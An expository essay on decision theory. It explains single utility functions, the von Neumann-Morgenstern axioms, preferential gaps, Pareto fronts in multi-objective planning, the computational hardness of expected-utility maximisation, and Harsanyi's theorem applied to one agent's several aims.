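# The case for a single utility function: ease of maximisation and protection from Dutch books and money pumps

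## What it means to have a single utility function

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a real number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent has a single utility function when one such function determines all its choices. The agent is usually a person, but the theory applies to anything that makes choices. Economists use utility functions to predict what consumers will buy and to explain why they take out insurance, and many philosophers include them in their accounts of rational choice.

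The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone choosing between two flats to rent. Flat A is small and central and costs £800 a month. Flat B is larger, in the suburbs, and costs £600. She scores each feature and adds up the scores.

| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Rent | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

Flat B has the higher total, 0 against −2. Whether she may simply add scores like this is a separate question about weighting several aims, and it has its own literature. Once she has the totals, she can compare flats without going back to their location, size and rent. A third flat with a total of 1, for example, would beat both of the others.

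### Preference, indifference and the preferential gap

Most people never write such a table, so decision theorists usually begin with preferences and ask when numbers could describe them. An agent's preferences are over prospects. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a prospect as a probability distribution over final outcomes. A final outcome is a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about. Moving into flat B for certain is a prospect, and so is a coin toss between A and B.

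The basic relation is "X is at least as preferred as Y", in symbols X ≽ Y. Three others follow from it:

- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not.
- Indifference, X ~ Y: both hold.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither holds.

A gap, where someone neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, is the unfamiliar case. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma takes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre. A young man in occupied France must choose between caring for his sick mother and joining the Resistance. After long thought he prefers neither, yet it would be odd to call him indifferent, as he might be between two tins of the same soup.

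Gustafsson calls a small improvement to one option a sweetening. Any sweetening turns indifference into a preference, but some sweetenings leave a gap unresolved. Suppose the flat-hunter is indifferent between two identical flats on different floors of one building. If the landlord takes £1 off the rent of the upper one, she will prefer it. Sartre's young man would rather fight in good boots than bad ones, but the offer of better boots if he joins the Resistance does not settle whether he should leave his mother. A large enough change might settle it.

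This is partly a stipulation. Gustafsson points out that if slightly worsening either option always led the agent to prefer the other, a preferential gap would be no different in practice from indifference, and he treats such cases as indifference.

The boots also show why no single utility function can represent the young man's preferences. Let M be staying with his mother, R the Resistance, and R+ the Resistance with boots. He has no preference between M and R, so a utility function u must have u(M) = u(R). He also has no preference between M and R+, so u(M) = u(R+), and therefore u(R) = u(R+). But he prefers R+ to R, which requires u(R+) > u(R), a contradiction.

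Whether people really have gaps in their preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Economists in the "revealed preference" tradition identify preferences with choices, and since an agent always ends up choosing something, there can be no gaps. Most philosophers and decision theorists, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgement that explains choice. On that view, the young man can pack his bag for the Resistance without having judged it better than staying, or exactly as good. But if he wavers between M and R, and still wavers after being offered the boots, even someone who looks only at choices might notice that he isn't choosing the way an indifferent person would.

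### The four axioms and the theorem

Thoma traces the practice of averaging over risks to the letters that Pascal and Fermat exchanged about gambling in 1654, where the quantity to average was money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging utility instead, partly because a fixed sum seems to bring less satisfaction to someone who already has a lot. Gabriel Cramer made the same proposal independently. Their proposal left open what utility was and why anyone should care about its average. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an answer that starts from axioms about preferences alone.

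They impose four conditions. Write pX + (1−p)Z for the prospect that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. Then, for all prospects X, Y and Z:

- Completeness. For any two prospects, at least one is at least as preferred as the other: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
- Transitivity. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence. Mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1−p)Z ≻ pY + (1−p)Z for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
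- Continuity. No outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1−p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1−q)Z.

Completeness excludes preferential gaps. To illustrate Independence, suppose the letting agency tosses a coin. On heads the flat-hunter gets a flat, and on tails she spends the year in a hostel. If she prefers flat B to flat A, she should prefer a toss that gives her B on heads to one that gives her A, because the chance of the hostel is the same in both.

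Continuity can seem plainly false because many people feel that no odds would persuade them to risk their life for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, which means accepting a very small chance of death for $10.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that

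X ≽ Y exactly when Σ p_X(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o)·u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability of outcome o in prospect X, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Each sum is an expected utility: the average of the prospect's utilities, weighted by their probabilities. (This version covers prospects with finitely many possible outcomes.)

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff in the gamble between those two that she finds exactly as good as Bangkok for certain. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4. Continuity, together with the other axioms, ensures that such a gamble exists.

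Suppose she faces a coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam. She finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so by Independence she can replace Bangkok with that gamble without making the toss better or worse. The toss then gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. The expected utility of the original toss is also 3/8 (½ × 3/4 + ½ × 0), so she prefers it to a one-in-three chance of Cardiff. Every prospect over the three cities can be reduced in this way to some chance of Cardiff, the best one, and its expected utility is that chance.

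The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If she had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok would have come out at 4, still three quarters of the way up, and the new numbers would have ranked every prospect as the old ones did. The theorem fixes utilities only up to scale and zero point, so if u represents her preferences, a·u + b does too, for any positive a and any b. It is therefore meaningless to call one outcome twice as good as another, but ratios of differences are meaningful. On both scales, the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff. The numbers also don't allow comparisons between people. Two travellers could share every preference over these prospects even if Cardiff thrilled one of them and the other disliked all three cities but Cardiff least.

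A "single" utility function is really a family of functions that differ only in scale and zero point. Without Completeness, the family is usually much more varied. Some theorists require only that an agent's preferences can be extended to a complete set without violating the other axioms. As Thoma notes, there will usually be several such extensions, each with its own utility function. For Sartre's young man, one extension might rank joining the Resistance above staying with his sick mother and another might rank it below, and his preferences are consistent with both.

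Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved a related theorem from different axioms, in which an agent's preferences determine both its utilities and its credences (its degrees of belief).

Both theorems concern only a ranking of options. They don't involve trades, an opponent, a sequence of choices or losses. If an agent violates one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, it follows only that no expected-utility function represents its preferences. Showing that the violation would make the agent lose something takes a further argument, usually a money pump. A money pump is a series of choices through which the agent's preferences lead it to pay for what it could have kept for free, and such arguments need premises of their own.

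### Ranking outcomes and ranking risks

If an agent's preferences over a finite set of options satisfy Completeness and Transitivity, an ordinal utility function can represent them. This is a weaker kind of utility function because its numbers show only how the agent ranks the options, with higher numbers for preferred options. The flat-hunter's totals could be −2 and 0, or 1 and 1,000, and she would still take flat B.

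Ordinal utilities are not enough to rank risky options. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares two coin tosses, one between outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, the other between outcomes with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first toss looks better. But the 5 only marks its outcome as the best of the four, and 10 would do equally well. With 10, the second average is 5, so the second toss looks better even though no preference has changed. Averages make sense only when the sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction provides utilities of this kind.

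For infinite sets, Completeness and Transitivity may not guarantee even an ordinal utility function. The standard counterexample, which the economist Gérard Debreu published in 1954, is the lexicographic ordering of pairs of real numbers. The pair with the larger first number ranks higher, and the second numbers count only when the first are equal. So (3, 0) beats (2, 1000), and (3, 1) beats (3, 0). This ranking is complete and transitive, but no real-valued function represents it.

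Dean gives a short proof in *Utility Maximization 2*. Suppose such a function u exists. For every real number a, the pair (a, 2) is preferred to (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1), and the numbers between those two values form an interval. For any b larger than a, the pair (b, 1) is preferred to (a, 2), so b's interval lies wholly above a's. Every real number therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap. Each interval contains a rational number (a fraction of whole numbers), so there must be at least as many rationals as reals. But the rationals are countable, meaning they can be listed one after another, and the reals are not, so u cannot exist.

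The proof uses only two values of the second number, so the counterexample works even if the second criterion is yes-or-no. For example, a tenant might always take the flat nearer the river and look for a balcony only to break exact ties. No utility function describes her preferences if distance varies continuously, but one does if she measures in whole centimetres: minus the distance in centimetres, plus a half for a balcony. Dean shows that a complete and transitive ranking of a countable set always has a utility function, and people can measure distance only to finite precision. The counterexample therefore seems to place little limit on real agents.

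This matters more when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose our tenant gives distance the same absolute priority when she ranks gambles. Let X be a riverside flat with a balcony, Y a riverside flat without one, and Z a flat a kilometre away. She prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires that she prefer some gamble between X and Z, with a nonzero chance of Z, to Y. But she prefers Y to every such gamble, because avoiding any chance of the distant flat matters more to her than having a balcony. Her preferences therefore violate continuity even with only three flats, so the theorem doesn't apply to her.

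### Computed utility and as-if utility

The flat-hunter and the traveller have utility functions in different senses. The flat-hunter has an explicit utility function, one that the agent or its designer actually calculates and tries to increase. She works out a number for each flat to find out which she prefers, then picks the flat with the highest. The traveller's utility function is an as-if representation, which describes her choices whether or not anything inside her computes it. The theorem derives this kind of function from preferences the agent already has.

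Philosophers have a related dispute about what utility is. Those Thoma calls realists think it is a psychological quantity, these days usually strength of desire, which agents can use to make decisions if they can identify it by introspection. Thoma imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat that has a 50% chance of being seaworthy. If the year is worth 200 with a sound boat and 20 with a leaky one, its expected utility is 110. Staying at home is worth 100, so living on the boat maximises expected utility. Constructivists regard utility as only a convenient way of describing preferences, which makes the advice to maximise expected utility close to empty. Agents already follow it by acting on their preferences if those preferences satisfy the axioms, and have no such function to maximise if they don't. The advice can sensibly mean only that one's preferences should satisfy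 the axioms.

The theorem establishes only an as-if utility function. It does not show that anything in the agent corresponds to u, and Thoma notes that preferences which fit expected utility may also fit other descriptions. An agent can have an explicit function without having an as-if one. The flat-hunter might total her scores carefully and still take flat A because she liked the light in the kitchen. If she does this often enough, her table will not describe her choices, and there may be no table that does.

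### One number and one value

An agent with a single utility function can care about more than one thing. It is compatible with pluralism, the view that there are several ultimate values, none of which reduces to the others or to some further value. It does not require monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value, such as pleasure. The flat-hunter, for example, cares about location, size and rent as separate things. Her table requires only that she can trade them off against each other, for instance by deciding how much more rent she would pay for a larger flat.

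Whether a pluralist about value can do the same depends on the difference between incommensurability and incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) takes its definitions of both from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Two values are incommensurable when they have no common unit for comparing them precisely. Two items are incomparable when no relation such as "better than" or "as good as" holds between them. Chang denies the common assumption that incommensurability implies incomparability. Friendship and money share no unit, but most people would say that a close friendship is worth more than £5.

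A single utility function can represent incommensurable values, because the von Neumann-Morgenstern construction doesn't require a common unit. It derives one from the agent's preferences between gambles. The philosopher James Griffin similarly argued that a scale for ranking different values need not measure some super-value, because the ranking comes first and the quantities are derived from it. His own scale was "worth to one's life", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pluralism raises the suspicion that this is a super-value after all. That suspicion is a problem for Griffin's pluralism, but less of a problem for a utility function that only describes someone's preferences, since it makes no claim about what is ultimately valuable.

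An agent that treats two options as incomparable has a preferential gap, and its preferences can't be represented by assigning each option a single number. Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, distinguishes two kinds of pluralist. Some think that many kinds of thing make a life go better but that all of them contribute the same kind of goodness, which serves as a common measure. Radical pluralists think that each contributes its own kind of goodness, so that love is good in a different way from achievement. Their view is attractive partly because it seems to allow for incomparability.

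Monism does not guarantee a utility function either. Franz Brentano thought it foolish to say that the pleasure of a good cigar, multiplied 127 or 1,077 times, would equal the pleasure of a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood suggests that a hedonist who agreed with him might believe that only pleasure is good and still find some pleasures incomparable. John Stuart Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures raises a different problem. If no amount of the lower can outweigh the higher, the two are comparable, since the higher is always better. But someone who ranked gambles on that principle would, like the tenant by the river, have a complete ranking that violates Continuity.

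### The two advantages

One advantage that advocates claim for a single utility function is that it is easy to maximise. The agent scores the options and takes the highest, with no conflicts left to resolve. This requires an explicit utility function. An as-if representation doesn't help someone trying to decide, because she would need her preferences before she could work out the numbers.

The other claim is that an agent whose choices fit one utility function, and whose credences obey the laws of probability, is safe from sure losses through money pumps and Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. An as-if representation is enough for this protection, because an exploiter can use only the trades and bets that the agent accepts, whether she decides by calculating utilities or by instinct.

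## What one number makes easier to compute, and what stays hard

Suppose the flat-hunter has a list of 1,000 flats and a total for each. To find a best one, she reads down the list and remembers which flat has the highest total so far. She compares each flat after the first with that one, so 999 comparisons are enough.

Now take away the totals and leave her only preferences between pairs of flats, with no pattern to them. She may prefer A to B and B to C, and nothing follows about A and C. There are 499,500 pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), and a full record of her preferences needs an entry for each. The record may also contain no best flat. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to the other 997, then whichever flat she takes, there is another she prefers. (Cycles like this also make the simplest money pumps possible.)

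These figures slightly overstate the benefit of using numbers, because most of the saving comes from Completeness and Transitivity. Someone whose preferences satisfy both can find a best flat in the same 999 comparisons without any scores, by reading down the list and remembering her favourite so far. Even if her preferences follow no pattern, she can avoid most of the table as long as she strictly prefers one flat in every pair. After 999 comparisons, every flat except the final favourite has lost at least once. She then needs at most 998 more to check the favourite against the flats it has not yet been compared with. If it loses to any of them, there is no best flat.

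With scores, she can rate each flat without looking at the others. If the scores are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, the same 1,000 numbers also determine her preference between any two gambles over flats. There are infinitely many such gambles, so no table of pairs could cover them.

### Maxima and directions

A finite set of scored options always has a highest score, but an infinite set may not. If someone can name any whole number and receive that many pounds, whatever number she names, a larger one would be better. The same problem can arise even when the scores have an upper limit. If she can name any number below 1, and higher is better, she could always have named the number halfway between her answer and 1.

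The extreme value theorem is the usual guarantee that a best option exists. It states that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. When a finite list of real numbers describes each option, a compact set is one that is bounded and includes its edges, such as the numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. Without continuity, there may be no best option, as when the score on this set equals x for every x below 1 but drops to 0 at x = 1.

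A single score can also guide an agent that has to improve by small steps because it cannot list its options. For example, someone might be adjusting the heating in her bedroom, where she sleeps best at 18°C and her orchids grow best at 22°C. She scores each aim by minus the squared distance from its ideal temperature. Warming the room helps both aims below 18°C, and cooling it helps both above 22°C. In between, every change helps one aim and harms the other, so the two separate scores give her no reason to move either way. Adding them gives her a direction, because the sum rises towards 20°C from both sides. If she counts sleep three times as heavily as orchids, the peak moves to 19°C.

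When there are many things to adjust, the gradient plays the same role. It is the direction in which the score rises fastest, and a search can follow it uphill. But a search that starts on a low hill will stop at that local peak, even if there is a higher one elsewhere.

### Planning with one value per state

The saving is larger when an agent has to plan ahead. The standard model is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action, which brings a reward and fixes the probabilities of the next state. The Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, finds a plan with the highest expected total reward:

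V_t(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{t+1}(s′) ]

V_t(s) is the most the agent can expect to collect from step t onwards if it is in state s. The reward for action a is r(s, a), and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that a leads to state s′. The agent starts with the last step, where nothing follows, and works backwards. With 10 states, 20 steps and two actions in every state, there are 2^200 ways to fix an action for each state at each step. The recursion finds a best one by filling in 200 values, each of which takes a comparison of two sums. (If the states are as numerous as chess positions, even one value per state is too many.)

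One value per state is enough because rewards add up. The reward an agent collects before reaching a state adds the same amount to the total for every continuation, so the best continuation is the same however the agent got there.

An agent with two aims and no weights between them has to store a set of vectors for each state instead of a single number. Suppose one continuation from a state yields 5 on the first aim and 1 on the second, and another yields 1 and 5. Neither is better, so the agent has to keep both. It can discard a result only if another dominates it, meaning the other is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. The achievable results that no other achievable result dominates form the Pareto front.

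The front can be enormous even in a simple problem. Suppose an agent faces 20 steps, numbered from 0 to 19, and at step i chooses whether to gain 2^i on aim one or on aim two. The gains are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 524,288, and every plan divides the same total, 1,048,575, between the two aims. Because the gains are powers of two, no two plans divide it in the same way, so the 2^20 = 1,048,576 plans all have different results. All of these results are on the front, because the total is fixed and a plan that gains more on one aim must gain less on the other. An agent that works backwards and stores every undominated result has two after one step, four after two, and over a million at the end.

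With fixed weights w₁ and w₂, the agent compares w₁ · 2^i with w₂ · 2^i at each step, for a total of 20 comparisons. Luo and Pappas (2026) point out in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* that a weighted sum of several costs is another cost that adds up over time, so the standard methods apply to it. They also note that combining the aims nonlinearly destroys the additivity that the Bellman recursion needs. Suppose our agent judges a plan by the smaller of its two totals. The best place for the last gain then depends on which aim is behind, so one value per state no longer tells the agent what to do.

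How an agent should choose its weights, and what they miss, is a separate problem. (Here, unequal weights give everything to the heavier aim.)

### How complicated a front can be

The count of a million assumes that the agent cannot randomise. If it can toss a coin of any bias to decide whether aim one or aim two gets everything, its expected totals can fall anywhere on the straight line between those two results. That line is the whole front, and its two endpoints describe it completely. The number of corners, or vertices, is therefore the better measure of complexity for agents that can randomise.

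*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gives a small example with three actions and two goals. The first reaches goal one with probability 0.6 and never reaches goal two. The second reaches goal two with probability 0.8 and never reaches goal one. The third reaches each goal with probability 0.5. The Pareto front consists of two line segments that meet at (0.5, 0.5), so it has three vertices.

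Etessami and colleagues also prove that some fronts are far more complicated, even with only two goals. In one family of decision processes, the front of the process with n states has n^Ω(log n) vertices, which means that the number grows at least as fast as n raised to a constant multiple of log n. This eventually overtakes every fixed power of n. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the front of a process with 1,024 states would have 2^100 vertices, or about 10^30. The proof starts from networks in which every link has two quantities to minimise, such as time and money. Earlier work had shown that the fronts of these networks have this many vertices. The proof turns each route through the network into a plan. The lower the route's total for one quantity, the more likely the plan is to reach the corresponding goal.

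An agent often doesn't need the whole front. It may only want to know whether some plan reaches goal one with probability at least 0.25 and goal two with probability at least 0.65. In the three-action example the answer is yes, because a fair coin toss between the second and third actions achieves this. Etessami and colleagues answer such questions in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the process. They can also compute an approximate front in polynomial time. For every achievable result, this front contains one that comes within a factor of 1 + ε on every goal, and the running time also depends on 1/ε. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) gives a similar result for long-run averages, such as a computer's performance and its power use. The running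 time of its method is exponential in the number of goals, so the method suits a few goals better than dozens.

More recent work computes exact fronts. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, study processes in which later rewards count for less. The front lies on the surface of a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and every vertex corresponds to a plan that doesn't randomise. They prove that, apart from rare coincidences in the numbers, plans at neighbouring vertices differ in only one state. Their algorithm uses this to move along the front:

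1. Pick any positive weights and solve the resulting single-aim problem, which gives one vertex.
2. Evaluate every plan that differs from this one in a single state, and work out which of them are its neighbours on the front.
3. Repeat step 2 for every new vertex until no more appear.

One test setting had 8 states and 7 actions, which gives about 5.8 million possible plans. But for any given plan, only 48 others differ from it in exactly one state.

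Luo and Pappas prove similar results for processes that the agent judges by long-run average cost. In their application, a sensor decides when to use energy to send an estimate to a receiver. Every vertex of the front is a threshold rule for when to transmit, and they find the exact front without solving any decision process.

These methods avoid searching plans that are not on the front, but they still have to process the ones that are. Li and colleagues' algorithm takes one round per vertex, so it could not feasibly handle 10^30 vertices. An agent with fixed weights needs only the first step.

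### Purchases whose values interact

Some maximisation problems stay hard even with fixed weights. The flat-hunter could find the highest total in 999 comparisons because she had a list of flats, but often the options are combinations of smaller choices. Thirty yes-or-no purchases make over a billion possible baskets. A shopper without a budget can decide on each item separately if a basket's value is the sum of its items' values, but she may have no such shortcut if an item's value depends on what else is in the basket.

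In an example from Camara's *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and she doesn't mind which kind it is. She picks one ticket for an apple and one for an orange, choosing for each whether it delivers on heads or tails of a single coin toss. She is sure to get a piece of fruit if she picks heads for one and tails for the other, but picking heads for both leaves her with nothing half the time. She can't see this by looking at the tickets one at a time, because each delivers with probability ½.

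With two fruits, she can check all four combinations. Camara asks what happens as the number of decisions, n, grows. In the model, the agent faces n separate menus and picks one gamble from each. With k gambles on each menu, there are k^n combinations, although a description of all the menus is only about n times as long as a description of one. Camara calls choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, whether or not the agent actually uses that function to choose. Choices are tractable if an algorithm could make them in time polynomial in the length of the menus' description.

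The first theorem covers agents that treat the n amounts as interchangeable, like an investor who doesn't care which asset a pound comes from. If P ≠ NP, such an agent can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is additively separable:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ)

An investor who cares only about her total income has a utility function of the form f(x₁ + x₂ + …), which is additively separable only if f is linear, and then she is indifferent to risk. So if she is risk-averse, she has no quick method that always finds the best combination of assets, even though she may be able to calculate the utility of any given set of payoffs quickly.

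Camara's hardness results all depend on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, or on stronger ones. P ≠ NP means that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed it, but there is no published proof. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still described the question as unsolved in late November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported talk of unpublished AI results the same day.

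The fruit tickets also show how the proof works. The problem MAX 2-SAT starts with a list of two-part conditions, such as "a is true or b is false", and the task is to set every letter to true or false so that as many conditions as possible hold. In the translation to shopping, each letter is a fruit with a "true" ticket and a "false" ticket. One condition is drawn at random, and a ticket delivers its fruit if its setting makes that condition hold. The shopper's chance of getting at least one piece of fruit then equals the share of conditions that hold. If she could always find her best tickets quickly, she could solve MAX 2-SAT quickly, which is impossible if P ≠ NP. Camara constructs a translation of this kind for every symmetric utility function that is not additively separable.

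### Choice bracketing

People often split a large decision into smaller ones and settle each without thinking about the rest. Economists call this choice bracketing, and a narrow bracketer makes every decision separately. Experimenters have studied choice bracketing since at least 1981. An agent with an additively separable utility function does as well by bracketing narrowly as it would by considering its decisions together, provided it can choose freely from each menu. Camara's first theorem shows that an agent that is rational, tractable and symmetric will choose exactly as a narrow bracketer would.

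Some interactions are manageable even without symmetry. In another of Camara's examples, someone decides where to live and what to buy. Say she is choosing between Los Angeles and Chicago, and considering 20 purchases such as snow boots, a swimsuit and a hammock. The value of each purchase depends on the city but not on the other purchases. There are 2^21 combinations, about 2.1 million, but she can find the best basket for each city in 20 comparisons, then compare the two baskets. Camara calls this kind of method dynamic choice bracketing. It would fail if every pair of purchases also interacted, so that the value of the boots, for example, depended on whether she bought a coat.

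The general condition limits how densely the decisions interact. In a graph with one dot for each decision, a line joins dots i and j unless u is the sum of two functions, one that ignores xᵢ and one that ignores xⱼ. The graph's Hadwiger number is the size of the largest group of dots, all joined to each other, that can be made by deleting dots and merging joined ones. u is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions.

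In the example of the two cities, the Hadwiger number is 2 however many purchases she considers. (The paper gives 1, but any graph with two connected points has a Hadwiger number of at least 2.) If every purchase interacts with every other, the Hadwiger number equals the number of purchases, and the condition fails.

Camara proves that an agent can be rational and tractable only if its utility function is Hadwiger separable. This result needs a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, called the non-uniform exponential time hypothesis. In the other direction, if a utility function is Hadwiger separable and easy to evaluate, dynamic choice bracketing can maximise it in polynomial time when the agent chooses freely from each menu. (For this general version, the agent may use some advice prepared in advance for problems of a given size.)

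Two common objections to results like these are that people are not computers and that an algorithm's worst case may be rare. Camara answers both in *Tractable Choice*, a short 2023 article. If a person could make the intractable choices, we could use her to solve problems that computer scientists think are fundamentally hard, which would be a remarkable discovery. As for worst cases, suppose a method finds the best option in a minute for 99% of menus but needs a year for the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and settle for something worse in the other 1%. Camara agrees that this may be perfectly reasonable, but it is not expected utility maximisation, which requires the best choice every time.

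That is true by definition, and it means the theorems are compatible with agents that almost always find the best option. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on how often people face the hard menus, which the proofs don't show.

### When inconsistent choices do better

An agent whose real objective is not Hadwiger separable cannot always find the best option. Camara shows that it can be a very bad idea for such an agent to maximise a simpler utility function instead, even though its choices would then be consistent.

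Here is a numerical version of the menu from the proof. Someone will draw a number from 1 to 100, and the agent has 98 decisions to make. In decision i, it chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if the number is i and one that pays £1 if the number is 99 or 100. It aims to maximise the expected square root of its total winnings.

A narrow bracketer takes the second kind of ticket every time, because it is twice as likely to pay. All 98 tickets then pay out together or not at all. The expected square root is 0.02 × √98, or about 0.2.

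A greedy agent takes the decisions in order, ignoring those still to come, and picks the ticket that adds most to its objective given the tickets it already has. It starts with a ticket for 99 or 100, which adds 0.02, while a ticket for a single number would add 0.01. A second ticket for 99 or 100 would add only 0.02 × (√2 − 1), about 0.008, so from then on the agent takes tickets for single numbers. It ends up with 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99, which is the best possible result here and five times what the bracketer gets. With 9,998 decisions and 10,000 numbers, the bracketer gets only about 2% of the best possible result.

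The general theorem covers objectives like this one, which are symmetric and increasing and have sufficiently strong diminishing returns. For any agent that is both rational and tractable, there are menus on which it gets a smaller and smaller fraction of the best possible result as the number of decisions grows. The greedy method is tractable and always gets at least half. But no continuous utility function fits its choices. (This theorem also assumes a strengthened form of P ≠ NP.)

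Camara's simple improvement is for the agent to compute both the consistent choice and the greedy one, then take whichever scores higher on its real objective. On menus like these, this agent never does worse than the consistent agent.

This creates a tension between the two advantages of a single utility function. An agent may have an explicit utility function that it can't maximise exactly, and may get the most utility it can by making choices that have no as-if representation. But having such a representation was supposed to be what protects an agent from money pumps. Camara compares agents one menu at a time, not over a series of trades, so the theorem doesn't show how much an exploiter could take from the greedy agent.

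### A budget is enough

Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, make a related criticism of Savage's version of expected utility theory. They first question Completeness. Ten goods make 1,024 possible bundles and therefore 523,776 pairs, and they doubt that anyone has preferences over so many. This is not very convincing by itself, because if the values of the goods add up, ten numbers are enough to rank every bundle.

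Their stronger argument uses the knapsack problem, where the value of a set is just the sum of its items' values. There are ten items, each with a value and a weight, and the task is to find the most valuable set that weighs no more than 265. The obvious method, packing the items with the most value per unit of weight first, gives a set worth 322 and leaves no room for anything else. The best set is worth 375 and weighs exactly 265. The weight limit makes the problem hard because taking one item can leave no room for another. Like MAX 2-SAT, the knapsack problem has no polynomial-time solution if P ≠ NP.

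People also find knapsack problems hard. In one experiment, participants had five minutes to solve problems with 10 to 12 items. About 77% found the best set in the easiest problems, where the obvious method works, but only about 7% did in the hardest.

Defenders of Savage can reply that people need only choose as if they maximised expected utility. Bossaerts and colleagues call this defence false, because someone whose choices always match the solution to an intractable problem has somehow solved it. Their argument seems right and applies to any as-if representation, since some process has to produce the choices.

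They also argue that people can't be expected to come close to the maximum, since for many problems approximating the best solution is as hard as finding it. The knapsack problem is an exception, because polynomial-time algorithms can get within any chosen percentage of the best value. A shopper on a budget may therefore lose very little by settling for an approximate solution.

One number is therefore easy to maximise when the agent is choosing from options it has already listed and scored, or planning with fixed weights and few enough states to store a value for each. Finding the best combination of many choices can still be intractable when their values interact or they share a budget, even if the agent can score any one combination instantly.

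## Turning several aims into one number

An agent with fixed weights can plan with one value per state instead of a Pareto front. This is a reason to use weights, but it doesn't show that a weighted sum is the right way to combine aims. Any rule that turns scores on several aims into one number is a scalarisation. A weighted sum is the simplest, but the agent could also multiply the scores or take the lowest.

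When the flat-hunter added up her scores for location, size and rent, she could easily have gone wrong by counting the same thing more than once. In a variation from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she also scores the length of the commute and how late she can get up. The central flat, A, gains a point for each, and flat B loses one for each. A now wins by 0 to −2, but only because she has counted its location three times.

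Features that don't overlap may not add up either. Suppose that among flats at £500 a month she prefers 50 m² in the centre to 40 m² by the beach, but among flats at £400 she prefers the one by the beach. No sum of separate scores fits this, because the rent adds the same amount to both flats in each pair. Her preferences are strongly separable if her ranking of flats that share some features never depends on what the shared features are. Debreu proved in 1960 that, under some technical conditions, complete and transitive preferences over three or more features fit a sum if and only if they are strongly separable. Two other theorems give reasons why an agent should add up separate scores.

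### Harsanyi's theorem within one agent

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining many people's preferences into one ranking for society. Nothing in the proof requires the preferences to belong to different people, so it also applies to several aims of one agent, such as someone who cares about her career and her family. It has three premises:

- Each aim has its own utility function, and one prospect is better than another for that aim if its expected utility is higher.
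- The agent's overall ranking of prospects satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.
- The overall ranking respects unanimity. If two prospects are equally good for every aim, the agent is indifferent between them. If one is better for some aim and worse for none, she prefers it.

It follows that her overall utility function is a weighted sum of the separate ones, apart from an arbitrary constant:

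U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight positive.

The scale of each uᵢ is arbitrary, so she could rescale them to make every weight 1. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until she decides what counts as one unit of career and one unit of family.

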